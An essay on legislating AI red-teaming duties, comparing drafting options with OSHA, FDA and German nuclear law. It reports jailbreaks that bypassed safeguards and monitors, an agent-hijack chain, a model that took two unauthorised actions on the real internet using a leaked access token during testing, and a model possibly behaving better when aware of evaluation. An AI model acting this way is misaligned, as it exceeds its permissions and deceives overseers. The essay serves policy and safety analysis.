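# Setting legal standards for AI safety testing: how statutes refer to changing industry practice

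## What red teaming is and how a law can refer to it

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs play an adversary and try to make a system fail or cause harm. By the 1960s the US military was using "red team" for the side that stood in for the Soviet Union, and computer security specialists later adopted the method to simulate break-ins. AI developers, or outsiders they invite, now use it to test models. For example, they try to get a model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or to take actions its user never asked for.

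Legislators in the United States and the European Union have begun to require such tests, mostly from developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several US laws and bills define these models as those built with more than 10^26 training operations, the arithmetic steps used to build a model. Amending a statute can take years, while a developer may change its testing methods between two releases three months apart. A legislature therefore needs to set a minimum standard, the least a developer must do to comply, without requiring everyone to keep using an old test. Older safety regimes have faced the same problem, but how well their solutions apply here depends on what red teaming consists of.

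### One exercise in detail

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models with Sol at the top. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the release, describes how testers attacked the model's safeguards. The main safeguards were training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests and separate monitoring programs that watch conversations and block harmful output. Outside testers worked within a narrow scope, looking for universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity and biology. A universal jailbreak is a trick that gets past the safeguards on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one.

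Four private red-teaming organisations started on 3 June and worked for more than a month. OpenAI chose organisations that knew its earlier models, and they used both human experts and automated attacks. They had much more access than a criminal would have. They could read the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations and immediately see how the safeguards had labelled each attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran several rounds of its own and also received the exact wording of the policies that the safeguards enforce.

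OpenAI counted an attack only if it drew forbidden output on several examples, judged against written grading criteria. It then tried promising attacks on longer work such as CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, because a jailbreak that leaves the model confused is of little use to an attacker. Alongside the outside testers, the company ran an automated search that used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under the best attack from that search and 83.6% without any jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time. After OpenAI added further protections, the same attack succeeded 0% of the time.

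That last number is for one attack. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each of them before launch, but UK AISI still expected more testing to find similar ones. With the previous model, GPT-5.5, UK AISI built a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't check the final fix because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration fault.

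A red-teaming exercise can show how much effort an attacker needs, but it does not end in a pass. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one in which a UK AISI team with skills in both AI attacks and biosecurity probed OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August. The team filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports. By the end, universal attacks took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded.

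### How far exercises differ

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) draws on 26 interviews and three public events, and finds that most exercises have the same four steps: gather a group of people, give them access to the system, invite them to provoke bad behaviour, and analyse the results. This description is broad enough to cover both the GPT-5.6 testing and an afternoon with volunteers.

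*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares six red-teaming exercises, most of them at large AI companies. Some companies held a single round, while others used early results to choose the next targets. Some teams were hand-picked experts with few limits on their time, some were crowdworkers with little time, and some were language models. The choice of team affected the findings, since crowdworkers short of time kept returning to the harms that were easiest to provoke and may have left harder attacks untried. Only half of the organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour they had found. The paper also points out that the definition of red teaming in the 2023 US executive order on AI left nearly all of these choices open.

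Testing time varies as much as staffing. The blogger miclchen gathered published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model and making some spot checks. UK AISI had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, while METR, a non-profit evaluator, had three weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), testers with three weeks or less can rarely design new methods or repeat failed tests. Access also varies, from "black-box", where testers see only the model's answers, to "white-box", where they can examine and alter its internal workings. *Frontier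 AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outsiders often get black-box access, and that the developer decides which kind they get.

People in the field do not agree on what the job is, either. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China. Their teams had between 4 and 50 members, and more than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience. Contractors described the work as simulated hacking. A tester inside a technology company said his job was to evaluate how systems and users react, and a team at a social media platform worked through an assigned list of keywords. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences in widely used collections of test prompts. One collection defines harm as what human raters judged harmful, another as a breach of the model's own safety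 constraints, and another as anything on a fixed list that includes violence, hate and self-harm. A model could therefore do well on one collection and badly on another.

Differences like these make results hard to compare even when everyone reports honestly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that a result means little unless the tester states which kind of attacker the test was meant to imitate, such as a bored teenager or a trained team. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its eventual users will have. A statute that required "red teaming" without specifying more would accept both three days of questions to a chatbot and the month of work on GPT-5.6.

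### Why the methods keep changing

Tests of AI models soon become less informative. When Phan and colleagues published Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, though the comparison is rough because that model worked with tools. The exam measures knowledge and reasoning, not safety, and a high score does not show whether a model refuses dangerous requests. But safety tests also become less informative. OpenAI built a harder set of forbidden requests because the older set had become "relatively saturated", meaning that scores were so close to the top that the test could no longer distinguish between models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this as a permanent problem with any fixed test,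 since questions leak into training data and developers optimise for the score.

Red-teaming attacks become less informative over time. Once developers have trained a model against a known jailbreak, trying it again shows only whether the old fix still holds. That is worth knowing, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company reran attacks from earlier testing periods on a later model. It also ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. A law that listed the old attacks would have required only the reruns, which are the less informative half of this work.

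AI systems with new abilities can fail in new ways. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, but when testers combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an intruder control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A test plan written for chatbots, which covers only prompts and answers, would not have included these tests.

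Agents also make testing riskier. In a later UK AISI exercise, whose results OpenAI published, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions on the real internet while trying to break into a simulated network. One involved an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. UK AISI considers it a possible cause that the testers had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. Test plans now need rules for containing the agent.

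A model may also notice that it is being tested. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research raised the possibility that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception partly reflected awareness that it was under evaluation. Tests made from ordinary use may be harder to spot. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI took past conversations with real users, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and counted the violations. OpenAI had tried this method on GPT-5.5, but had since changed the method so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts. The reports on the two models are about three months apart.

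Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the first assessment in which outsiders had employee-like access to a developer's internal systems took place in March 2026, so a statute written in 2025 could hardly have described this kind of testing.

### Seven ways to write the duty

Coglianese's *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards* uses a standard legal example, contrasting "do not exceed 55 miles per hour" with a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. For red teaming, a legislature has more than two options and can combine them. The options differ in how certain a developer can be beforehand that it complies, how fast a new method becomes part of the duty, and how far people answerable to voters decide the duty's content. The clauses below are illustrations and come from no actual law.

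The plainest course is to write the test into the text.

> Before releasing a frontier model, the developer shall give two independent teams at least 20 business days to try to bypass the model's safeguards against biological and cyber misuse, and shall repeat every successful attack after correcting the fault.

Anyone can count the teams and days this clause requires, and elected members have voted on every word of it. But only another vote can change it. The number of days would probably go out of date slowly, but the list of risks would go out of date quickly. For example, the clause doesn't cover an agent that deletes its user's files, and it still wouldn't if that problem became common.

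With a static reference, a statute leaves the detail to one dated edition of an outside document, and later editions do not change what the statute requires. In most cases the document is a technical standard, which is a published set of requirements or methods, usually written by a private standards body. For example, a statute could refer to AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations of AI models.

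> The developer shall have the model tested in accordance with AEF-1, as published in 2025.

Legislators can read that edition before they adopt it, so they keep control while borrowing expertise they lack. But the law can still become outdated, since a better edition in 2027 would not bind anyone until legislators acted again. Coglianese explains that the private document becomes binding while its publisher keeps the copyright, so people may have to pay to read the law. The reference can also leave the law uncertain. AEF-1 calls for "sufficient technical access", which does not settle the argument about black-box and white-box testing.

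A dynamic reference, to the document as its publisher amends it from time to time, takes only a few different words.

> The developer shall have the model tested in accordance with AEF-1, as amended from time to time.

Under a dynamic reference, a new edition binds on the day it appears. Developers can still look up their duty, but they must keep checking for new editions. Dynamic references also reduce democratic control, because the people who write AEF-1 could tighten or weaken the law without any vote, and businesses often have a strong influence on the bodies that write standards. US federal agencies may not use dynamic references in their rules.

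A legislature can also use an open-ended term instead of naming a document. Readers must look to current practice or knowledge for the meaning of such a term.

> The developer shall red-team the model in accordance with the state of the art.

This clause never needs amending, and no private body controls what it requires. It is also the least certain of the seven, at least until a regulator or a court has ruled on it, and by then the state of the art has changed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows the problem on a small scale. It calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers, and Charnock and colleagues had to construct three levels of access to make the word specific. They matched "best practice" to the lowest level, black-box access with minimal information. Another weakness of terms tied to what companies do is that practice can get worse. Future of Life Institute's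 *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies' risk assessment from C+ down to F, also found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally when they neared a danger threshold. If the companies cut their testing as well, a duty to follow "industry practice" would require less of them.

In rulemaking, an agency makes binding rules under powers granted by the statute. In the US, it usually does so after public notice and comment. An advisory body can recommend what the rules should contain but cannot bind anyone.

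> The agency shall set minimum requirements for red teaming by rule, on the advice of a committee of independent testers, developers and academic researchers, and shall review the requirements every 12 months.

A finished rule can be as exact as a statute, and it is signed by officials who answer to elected politicians. Updating it is easier than passing a new statute but harder than issuing a new edition of a private document. How well this works depends largely on whether the agency has the staff to judge the advice it receives and whether it completes its review within the 12 months. If it misses the review, the old rule stays in force.

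Some laws state a general duty and give a legal advantage to developers who follow a named document. Under a presumption of conformity, a developer who follows the document is treated as meeting the legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. A safe harbour protects a developer who follows it from some or all liability.

> The agency shall presume that a developer has met its duty to red-team if it followed a technical standard on the agency's current list, unless evidence shows otherwise.

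> No court shall impose a civil penalty for inadequate red teaming on a developer that followed a technical standard on the agency's current list.

Developers who want certainty can use a listed test, and those with a better method can use that and defend it. The agency can revise the list without amending the statute, so public control depends on who decides what goes on it. The danger is that developers will run only the listed test. If its attacks are outdated, the presumption at least lets a regulator present evidence that the model was easy to break, while the safe harbour, as drafted here, would still protect the developer.

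Finally, a law can require disclosure and no test.

> Within 30 days of release, the developer shall publish who red-teamed the model, with what access and for how long, what they found, and which findings it has not corrected. It may withhold details that would help an attacker.

The questions in such a clause stay relevant longer than any testing method. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) includes a list from a workshop that covers the model version, the imagined attacker, the team's composition, its time and computing power, its access, and who may see the report. Every item still applies to the GPT-5.6 exercise two years later. Elected legislators decide what the public gets to know, and a developer can easily tell whether it has answered. But the clause sets no minimum for the testing itself, so a company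 that tested for only an afternoon complies if it discloses that.

Pressure to do better has to come from readers, who often cannot check what they read. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, and that such practices are common across the industry. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the terms for outside testers range from independent publication to excerpts in a system card over which OpenAI has the final say. Lee (2024) argues in *No Safety Without Standards* that a published vulnerability can serve as a blueprint for attackers, so it is hard to avoid letting companies withhold details. That permission also gives them a respectable reason to leave out embarrassing results.

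## Private standards in American workplace and medical device law

American agencies have relied on private safety standards for more than fifty years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, turned private standards into binding rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, instead keeps a list of standards that manufacturers may use as evidence. Both agencies draw mainly on consensus standards, which are technical standards from bodies that follow open procedures and seek agreement among interested parties.

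### OSHA and the forklift standard of 1969

When Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, it wanted workers to have enforceable protection quickly. For two years, Section 6(a) of the Act, reproduced in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, required the Secretary of Labor to adopt existing national consensus standards and federal standards as binding rules, except where a standard would not improve safety. If two standards conflicted, the Secretary had to adopt the more protective one. The Secretary could skip the ordinary rulemaking procedure, including public comment, and OSHA adopted many standards on a single day in May 1971.

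OSHA adopted the 1969 edition of B56.1, a standard for forklifts and similar vehicles from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body. OSHA's rule still requires new trucks to meet that edition's design and construction requirements. Its power to adopt such standards without the usual rulemaking expired in 1973. To change the rule now, OSHA must follow section 6(b) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act. It must publish a proposal, take written comments for 30 days and hold a hearing if someone objects and requests one. Consulting an advisory committee first can add up to 270 days. Anyone the new rule would harm can then challenge it in a federal appeals court.

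Meanwhile, the forklift committee revised B56.1 twelve times between 1975 and 2020, by OSHA's count in the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official gazette. The committee also moved driverless vehicles and rough-terrain forklifts into separate volumes. Manufacturers followed the new editions, so a forklift built in 1990 would typically meet the 1988 edition, while the law still referred to the 1969 one.

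In a letter to a member of the public, OSHA (2001) explained that it would not cite an employer who followed a newer edition of a standard than the one its rules cite, as long as the newer edition was at least equally protective. OSHA treats such a breach as *de minimis*, or too slight to matter. Its inspectors record a violation, but the employer pays no penalty and has nothing to correct (OSHA, 2004). For some equipment, OSHA has made the comparison itself. In 1996 it added an appendix to its scaffolding rules listing later standards for aerial lifts that it considers equivalent to the 1969 one.

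This policy protects employers who do more than the old edition requires, but it can't raise the minimum, so an employer whose new truck meets only the 1969 edition has complied with the rule. A newer standard can sometimes count against an employer through the Act's general duty clause, which requires workplaces to be free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. According to OSHA's 2001 letter, an industry standard can be evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and that a remedy is feasible.

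The policy also depends on judging which of two editions protects people better. That is fairly easy for the steel guard over a forklift driver's head. It would be much harder to compare two red-teaming exercises, one with better experts and the other with more time and deeper access to the model.

In 2022 OSHA proposed to make this tolerance part of the rule. New trucks would have to meet the latest editions, or the employer could show that a truck built to some other standard, including a future edition, was at least as protective. Employers who followed the committee's newer editions would then be complying with the law, whereas today they are in breach and OSHA overlooks it. OSHA asked the public whether employers should have to show that a newer edition is good enough, or whether OSHA should have to show that it isn't. The agency expected no new costs, since manufacturers already built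 to the newer editions.

Even this apparently uncontroversial change has stalled. A government agenda published in 2025 scheduled the final rule for as early as November, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration publishes its latest regulatory agenda*. The next agenda, in July 2026, moved it to "long-term actions", Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026) reports. J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that this label means the agency expects to do nothing on the rule for 12 months.

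Other references have aged worse. One OSHA rule on storage tanks cited a 1951 specification for riveted oil tanks as one way to meet a general requirement of good design. The publisher withdrew the specification in 1974 and stopped supplying copies, but OSHA (2005) did not remove the reference until 31 years later. The most harmful example is the agency's limits on chemicals in workplace air. ISHN's *OSHA* (2015) reported that 95% of them had not changed since 1971, and that the head of OSHA called the agency's exposure standards "dangerously out of date". OSHA's tolerance for employers who do better does not help workers whose employers keep to the old limits.

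Haste in 1971 also caused errors. The US Department of Labor's *Powered Industrial Trucks* (2003) deleted a rule on lifting people with forklifts, after about three decades, because OSHA had taken it from a non-mandatory part of a consensus standard.

### How the FDA's list works

The FDA's power to recognise standards comes from section 514(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 1997. Before selling many kinds of device, a manufacturer must send the FDA a premarket submission with evidence that the device meets the legal requirements. Manufacturers can use recognised standards to simplify part of that evidence.

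Once a standards body publishes a standard, the FDA can consider recognising it, either on its own initiative or on request. According to FDA's *Webinar Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards Final Guidance* (2020), the agency intends to answer every request within 60 days and publishes its reasons for accepting or refusing. FDA's *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2020) lets the agency recognise all, part or none of a standard. RAPS (2020), a society of regulatory professionals, reported that grounds for refusal include scientifically unacceptable methods and impeding technical progress.

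Partial recognition lets the FDA accept a useful standard without accepting everything in it. ISO 10993-1 is an international standard for judging whether the materials in a device could harm the body. A new edition came out in November 2025, and the FDA recognised it on 25 May 2026. According to Freyr's *United States Revises FDA Recognition for ISO 10993-1 Medical Device Standard* (2026), the FDA excluded the clause on estimating biological risk and a phrase elsewhere about consumer products.

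Once a standard is on the list, a manufacturer may include a declaration in its submission certifying that the device conforms to the standard. The FDA can ask for the supporting data, and it must accept the declaration unless the data fail to show conformity or the standard does not apply to the device. A manufacturer that thinks the standard is wrong for its product can submit other evidence instead.

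When a new edition of a standard appears, the FDA can recognise it and set a transition period during which it still accepts declarations to the old edition. After that, it accepts new declarations only to the new edition. According to FDA training slides, the agency can withdraw recognition when a newer version has replaced the standard or when the standard is no longer appropriate for meeting a requirement. Manufacturers can check the public database, where each entry has a sheet giving the extent of recognition, the reasons for it and any transition period.

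The FDA revises this list in bulk. In one February 2026 notice, it made 31 additions and more than 75 modifications, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Updates Recognized Standards List* (2026). The changes applied from 19 February, the day the notice came out. The agency accepts comments on the list at any time, according to FDA's *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards, Recognition List Number* (2026), but did not have to collect them before making these changes.

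The FDA can move this fast because recognition leaves the manufacturer's legal duty unchanged. The device must meet the same requirements before and after the notice, and the manufacturer can still show compliance in another way. The standards OSHA references, however, are part of the employer's legal duty, so replacing one changes what employers must do. Congress made such changes subject to comment periods, hearings and court review.

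Manufacturers may ignore the standards on the FDA's list, so the list does not set a minimum. For devices, the minimum comes from the statute and from the FDA's reviewers, who can refuse a submission with weak evidence. If a legislature copied only the list for red teaming, the standards on it would be optional. The legislature would also need to create a general duty to test and a body with the power and skill to reject a poor test.

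### Why federal rules name an edition

OSHA could not have avoided its problem by referring to B56.1 "as amended". Federal regulations (1 CFR part 51) let an agency make a document part of a rule without reprinting it, which is called incorporation by reference, but this covers only the edition that the Director of the Federal Register has approved. The agency must also show that the people affected can reasonably obtain the document. For its forklift proposal, OSHA pointed to websites that sell the standards and to its own offices, where people can typically read them.

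This rule exists partly because people should be able to find out what the law requires on a given day, and partly because of a long-standing objection to letting private bodies make law. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let a majority of coal producers and miners fix working hours for the whole industry. Naming an edition addresses this objection by leaving the choice of text to officials.

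*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes the wider problem as a "democratic deficit" because governing AI involves many decisions about values, and private actors make those decisions if industry writes the technical standards. In red teaming, one such decision is how much successful misuse a developer may accept before it must delay a release. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so the warning comes partly from inside the industry.

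Federal policy nevertheless favours private standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs agencies to use consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Circular A-119, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains how agencies should do this. Its criteria for standards bodies are open membership, a balance of interests, fair procedures and a right of appeal. OSHA's statute also favours consensus standards by requiring the agency to publish its reasons whenever a rule differs substantially from an existing one.

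Together these laws produce the forklift problem. Congress encourages agencies to adopt standards that private bodies will keep revising, but part 51 limits each reference to the edition the agency adopted. The 1995 Act does not excuse agencies from updating those references.

### Who can read the law

Copyright is a further difficulty with borrowed standards, because private bodies own them and many rely on income from selling them. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled for Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that had posted standards from ASTM and other bodies after governments made them law. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* explains that the court held this non-commercial posting to be fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Europe's courts have heard a similar dispute over harmonised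 standards.

On 7 April 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, reached a similar view about UpCodes, a for-profit website that posts building codes along with the ASTM standards they refer to. The court refused ASTM a preliminary injunction, which would have made UpCodes take down ten standards during the lawsuit. According to LawSites' *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes' Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely* (2026), the court found that three of the four fair-use factors favoured UpCodes and that the fourth was equivocal. The court reasoned that ASTM publishes standards to tell industry about current best practice, while UpCodes posts the old editions to tell people what the law is.

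ASTM had since updated nine of the ten standards, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). The gap between the legal edition and the current one, which causes OSHA so much trouble, helped UpCodes because an engineer who wants current practice still has a reason to buy from ASTM. The court ruled only on who was likely to win, so the case is not settled. Copyright holders also dispute the court's reasoning. The Copyright Alliance argues in *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* that the judges confused UpCodes' stated mission with the actual purpose of its copying.

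Congress is considering a compromise, the Pro Codes Act, which would let a standards body keep its copyright after a government adopts its text, provided it posts the text online for free. The House voted 248 to 127 in favour of an earlier version, but the bill failed because a fast-track procedure required a two-thirds majority, according to The Lobby News' *Pro Codes Act*. Two Democrats and two Republicans sponsored the U.S. Senate's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* (2026), which went to the Judiciary Committee in March. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the proposal in April.

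Standards bodies disagree about the Pro Codes Act. The National Fire Protection Association supports the bill and says it needs income from sales and licences to write standards for new risks, as HPAC Engineering's *NFPA Backs 'Pro Codes Act' to Preserve Standards Copyright Protection* (2026) reported. Venneri, testifying for the engineering society ASME, objected that a single rule for all publishers would favour some business models over others. A body that earns its money from training or certification, for example, can more easily give its texts away. Research libraries oppose the bill because they think it would interfere with their own ability to give the public access to the law, according to the Association of Research Libraries' *Libraries Oppose the Protecting and Enhancing Public Access to Codes (Pro Codes)* (2026).

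Free access would matter a good deal for a red-teaming standard, because outside researchers could hardly judge whether a developer had tested properly if they had to pay to read the standard.

### Private standards for AI

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) make the fullest recent case for relying on private bodies. They call private standards a "second-best" solution and compare them with regulation as it works in practice, because no real institution is expert, fast and democratic all at once. They would keep the standards voluntary, but have the government punish companies that falsely claim to follow them, police anticompetitive behaviour in the standards committees, and threaten regulation if the results were poor. OSHA's experience supports their complaint that compulsory specifications tend to stay in force after they stop being useful.

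Supporters of private standards argue first that industry has more expertise than regulators. New AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 a year in industry, so agencies struggle to hire them, and people who build models learn of failures before regulators do. Second, technology can outpace statutes. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A few months later, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched leading Western systems with far less computing power, which cast doubt on the threshold before it could have taken effect. Finally, companies can follow one private standard in many countries. For example, FDA's *Recognition of Standards and Withdrawal* notes that medical device manufacturers can also use recognised standards to help meet European device law.

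The claim about speed is weaker for red teaming. The forklift committee was far quicker than OSHA, but it revised B56.1 only about once every four years on average, while OpenAI reworked one of its tests within about three months. Mueller and Yoo concede that open committees slow down as more people join, and that majority votes, though quicker, can leave the outvoted members feeling excluded.

They also warn against writing standards too early. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) planned a set of computer-network standards in advance, with the backing of many governments, but the standards were too complicated. The protocols that were widely adopted instead came from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which looked for working software before it approved a design. For red teaming, this suggests waiting to standardize a method until it has found real faults,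 but developers may have fixed those faults by the time the standard appears.

Industry control is the more serious objection. Large companies pay specialists to work on standards full-time, while charities and academics often can't afford to take part. "Consensus" also doesn't require everyone to agree. Mueller and Yoo imagine a committee in which civil society groups make up 15% of the members and most of them object to a proposal. The other 85% could still declare consensus if they had made a genuine effort to resolve the objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants, which would give the outvoted 15% a veto.

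They add that big companies also dominate agency rulemaking, and that companies check one another because chipmakers and model developers, for example, want different things. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker for frontier AI, because only a few companies build frontier models and all of them would bear the cost of stricter tests. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point to a further conflict of interest, since the companies that sell AI help design the evaluations that are then used both as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation.

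Companies readily adopt voluntary standards that make their products work together, such as Wi-Fi, but a demanding red-teaming standard mostly brings them costs and delay. Mueller and Yoo accept that standards of this sort need outside pressure, and they look to lawsuits, the threat of regulation, and public anger at companies that choose a weaker standard. Those pressures did not stop four leading developers from weakening or dropping their pledges to pause. A lawsuit might work better, since a court can treat a widely accepted standard as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done.

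Mueller and Yoo are unhappy with some of the current standards bodies. ISO and its sister organisation for electrical standards began their joint AI programme in 2017, but independent experts and civil society groups can formally take part only through national standards bodies, which set their own membership rules. The programme's main AI management standard costs 199 Swiss francs a copy.

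## German nuclear law and the "state of science and technology"

Under section 7(2) of Germany's Atomic Energy Act of 1959, authorities may license a nuclear plant only if the applicant has taken the precautions against damage that are necessary according to the "state of science and technology". The Act doesn't list those precautions, so it can't go out of date in the way OSHA's forklift rule did. Legislators chose an open-ended term so that precautions would develop along with knowledge, according to *Constitution and Laws*, an overview by the German environment ministry (BMUV).

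The wording came before the Federal Constitutional Court through a lawsuit over a fast breeder, a reactor that makes plutonium as well as power, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. Authorities issued the first construction permit in December 1972, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have it revoked, according to Kommers's *Kalkar Case 1* (1997), which translates part of the decision into English. He lost at first, but the appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete conditions for such a dangerous technology, and it referred the question to the Constitutional Court. *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), an abstract of the referral, reports the appeal court's view that section 7 violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law in so far as it allowed fast breeders. The Constitutional Court unanimously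 rejected that view on 8 August 1978.

### Three formulas

The court compared three phrases that German statutes use to tie legal duties to technical knowledge. To see how they differ, suppose researchers have built a sensor that detects cracks in a reactor's cooling pipes weeks before existing instruments do. Trials on full-size pipes have shown that it works, but only three of the country's twenty plants have installed it.

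The least demanding phrase is "generally recognised rules of technology", which appeared in a 1968 law on machine safety. Authorities and courts only have to find out what most practitioners think. *Technische Regeln im Spannungsfeld zwischen Selbstverwaltung und gesetzlichen Vorgaben* (2005), an article in the gas and water industry journal energie | wasser-praxis, adds that a measure must have proved itself in practice or be about to do so. The evidence would therefore be published technical rules and what engineers usually do. Common practice is enough, so the seventeen plants without the sensor comply. The court objected that a law with this wording always lags behind technical progress.

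The second phrase, "state of the art of technology", appears in Germany's main law on air pollution and noise. The EU's AI Act also uses "state of the art" in its rules for general-purpose models. In the full decision, which Taiwan's Judicial Yuan has published in Chinese translation, the court explained that the German phrase moves the legal requirement to the front line of technical development. Authorities and courts must engage with disputes between engineers and decide what is necessary and suitable, and neither general recognition nor proof in everyday use is decisive. In the sensor example, they would look at the trials, the records of the three plants and the opinions of leading specialists. The other seventeen plants could not defend themselves by pointing to each other, and would probably have to install the sensor if it was affordable. BAFU's *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*,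 a legal opinion for the Swiss government, describes this level as technology that plants can use on economically acceptable terms.

The "state of science and technology" standard goes further and requires whatever precautions the latest scientific findings show to be necessary, even if engineers cannot yet build them. The licensing authority has to rely on research, and when experts disagree, it has to take a position on the science. If the research shows that plants need early crack detection to prevent damage, an applicant must provide it, even if no other plant has done so. If nobody could yet build a working sensor, the authority would have to refuse the licence.

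### Why the court accepted the wording

The court agreed with the farmer's side that parliament must make the essential decisions itself, above all where they affect fundamental rights. Whether to allow nuclear power is one of these decisions, but parliament had already made it in the 1959 Act. The Act permitted nuclear power, made the protection of life, health and property one of its purposes, and set the general conditions for a licence. It also covered fast breeders, since it counted plutonium 239 among nuclear fuels. Parliament did not have to state in the Act which dangers it was willing to accept. The court pointed out that road traffic law contains no statement that parliament accepts the risks of driving, and nobody considers it unconstitutional for that reason.

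On the remaining complaint, that the wording was too vague, the court held that the precision a statute needs depends on its subject, and that fast-changing subjects need less. A reactor's safety depends on many things, including its materials, the methods of calculation and the behaviour of its staff, and each new safeguard changes how much the others matter. Agencies can adjust to these changes more easily than parliament can. The court said rigid rules would be "regression at the expense of safety" (Kommers's translation).

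Lawyers usually defend precise statutes on the grounds that they protect the person who has to obey them, in this case the plant's operator. The court also considered the rights of the plant's neighbours, and reasoned that a vague rule that followed the science would protect them better than a precise but outdated one. It called this "dynamic protection of fundamental rights".

The court tolerated uncertainty in a law at least where parliament would otherwise have to pass impractical rules or none, but it did not approve every vague law. It expected the uncertainty to decrease as regulations, agency practice and judgments accumulated. It also left parliament free to set fixed limits for factors that seemed stable enough, such as certain kinds of radiation exposure. Parliament remains responsible even when it uses an open-ended term. If unforeseen developments undermine the basis of its original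 decision, the constitution may require it to reconsider.

The reasoning ended with residual risk, the risk that remains after all necessary precautions. Human knowledge comes from experience and later experience can correct it, so a law that demanded absolute safety would rule out almost every technology. According to the passage BMUV quotes, authorities may grant a licence only if damage is "practically ruled out". The worse the possible damage, the lower its probability must be. All citizens must bear any uncertainty beyond the limits of "practical rationality".

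The court gave no number for that limit. In *Technische Risiken und Recht* (1981), a collection of lectures by Benda, Joschek and colleagues, the law professor Fritz Ossenbühl noted that one can always imagine a little more safety, for example by building reactors underground. Someone therefore has to decide when to stop adding precautions, and a regulator applying this formula to red teaming would face the same decision. It would have to decide whether the jailbreaks that UK AISI kept finding in GPT-5.6 were a residual risk or a sign that the developer had not yet taken the necessary precautions and so could not release the model.

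### What uncertainty cost the industry

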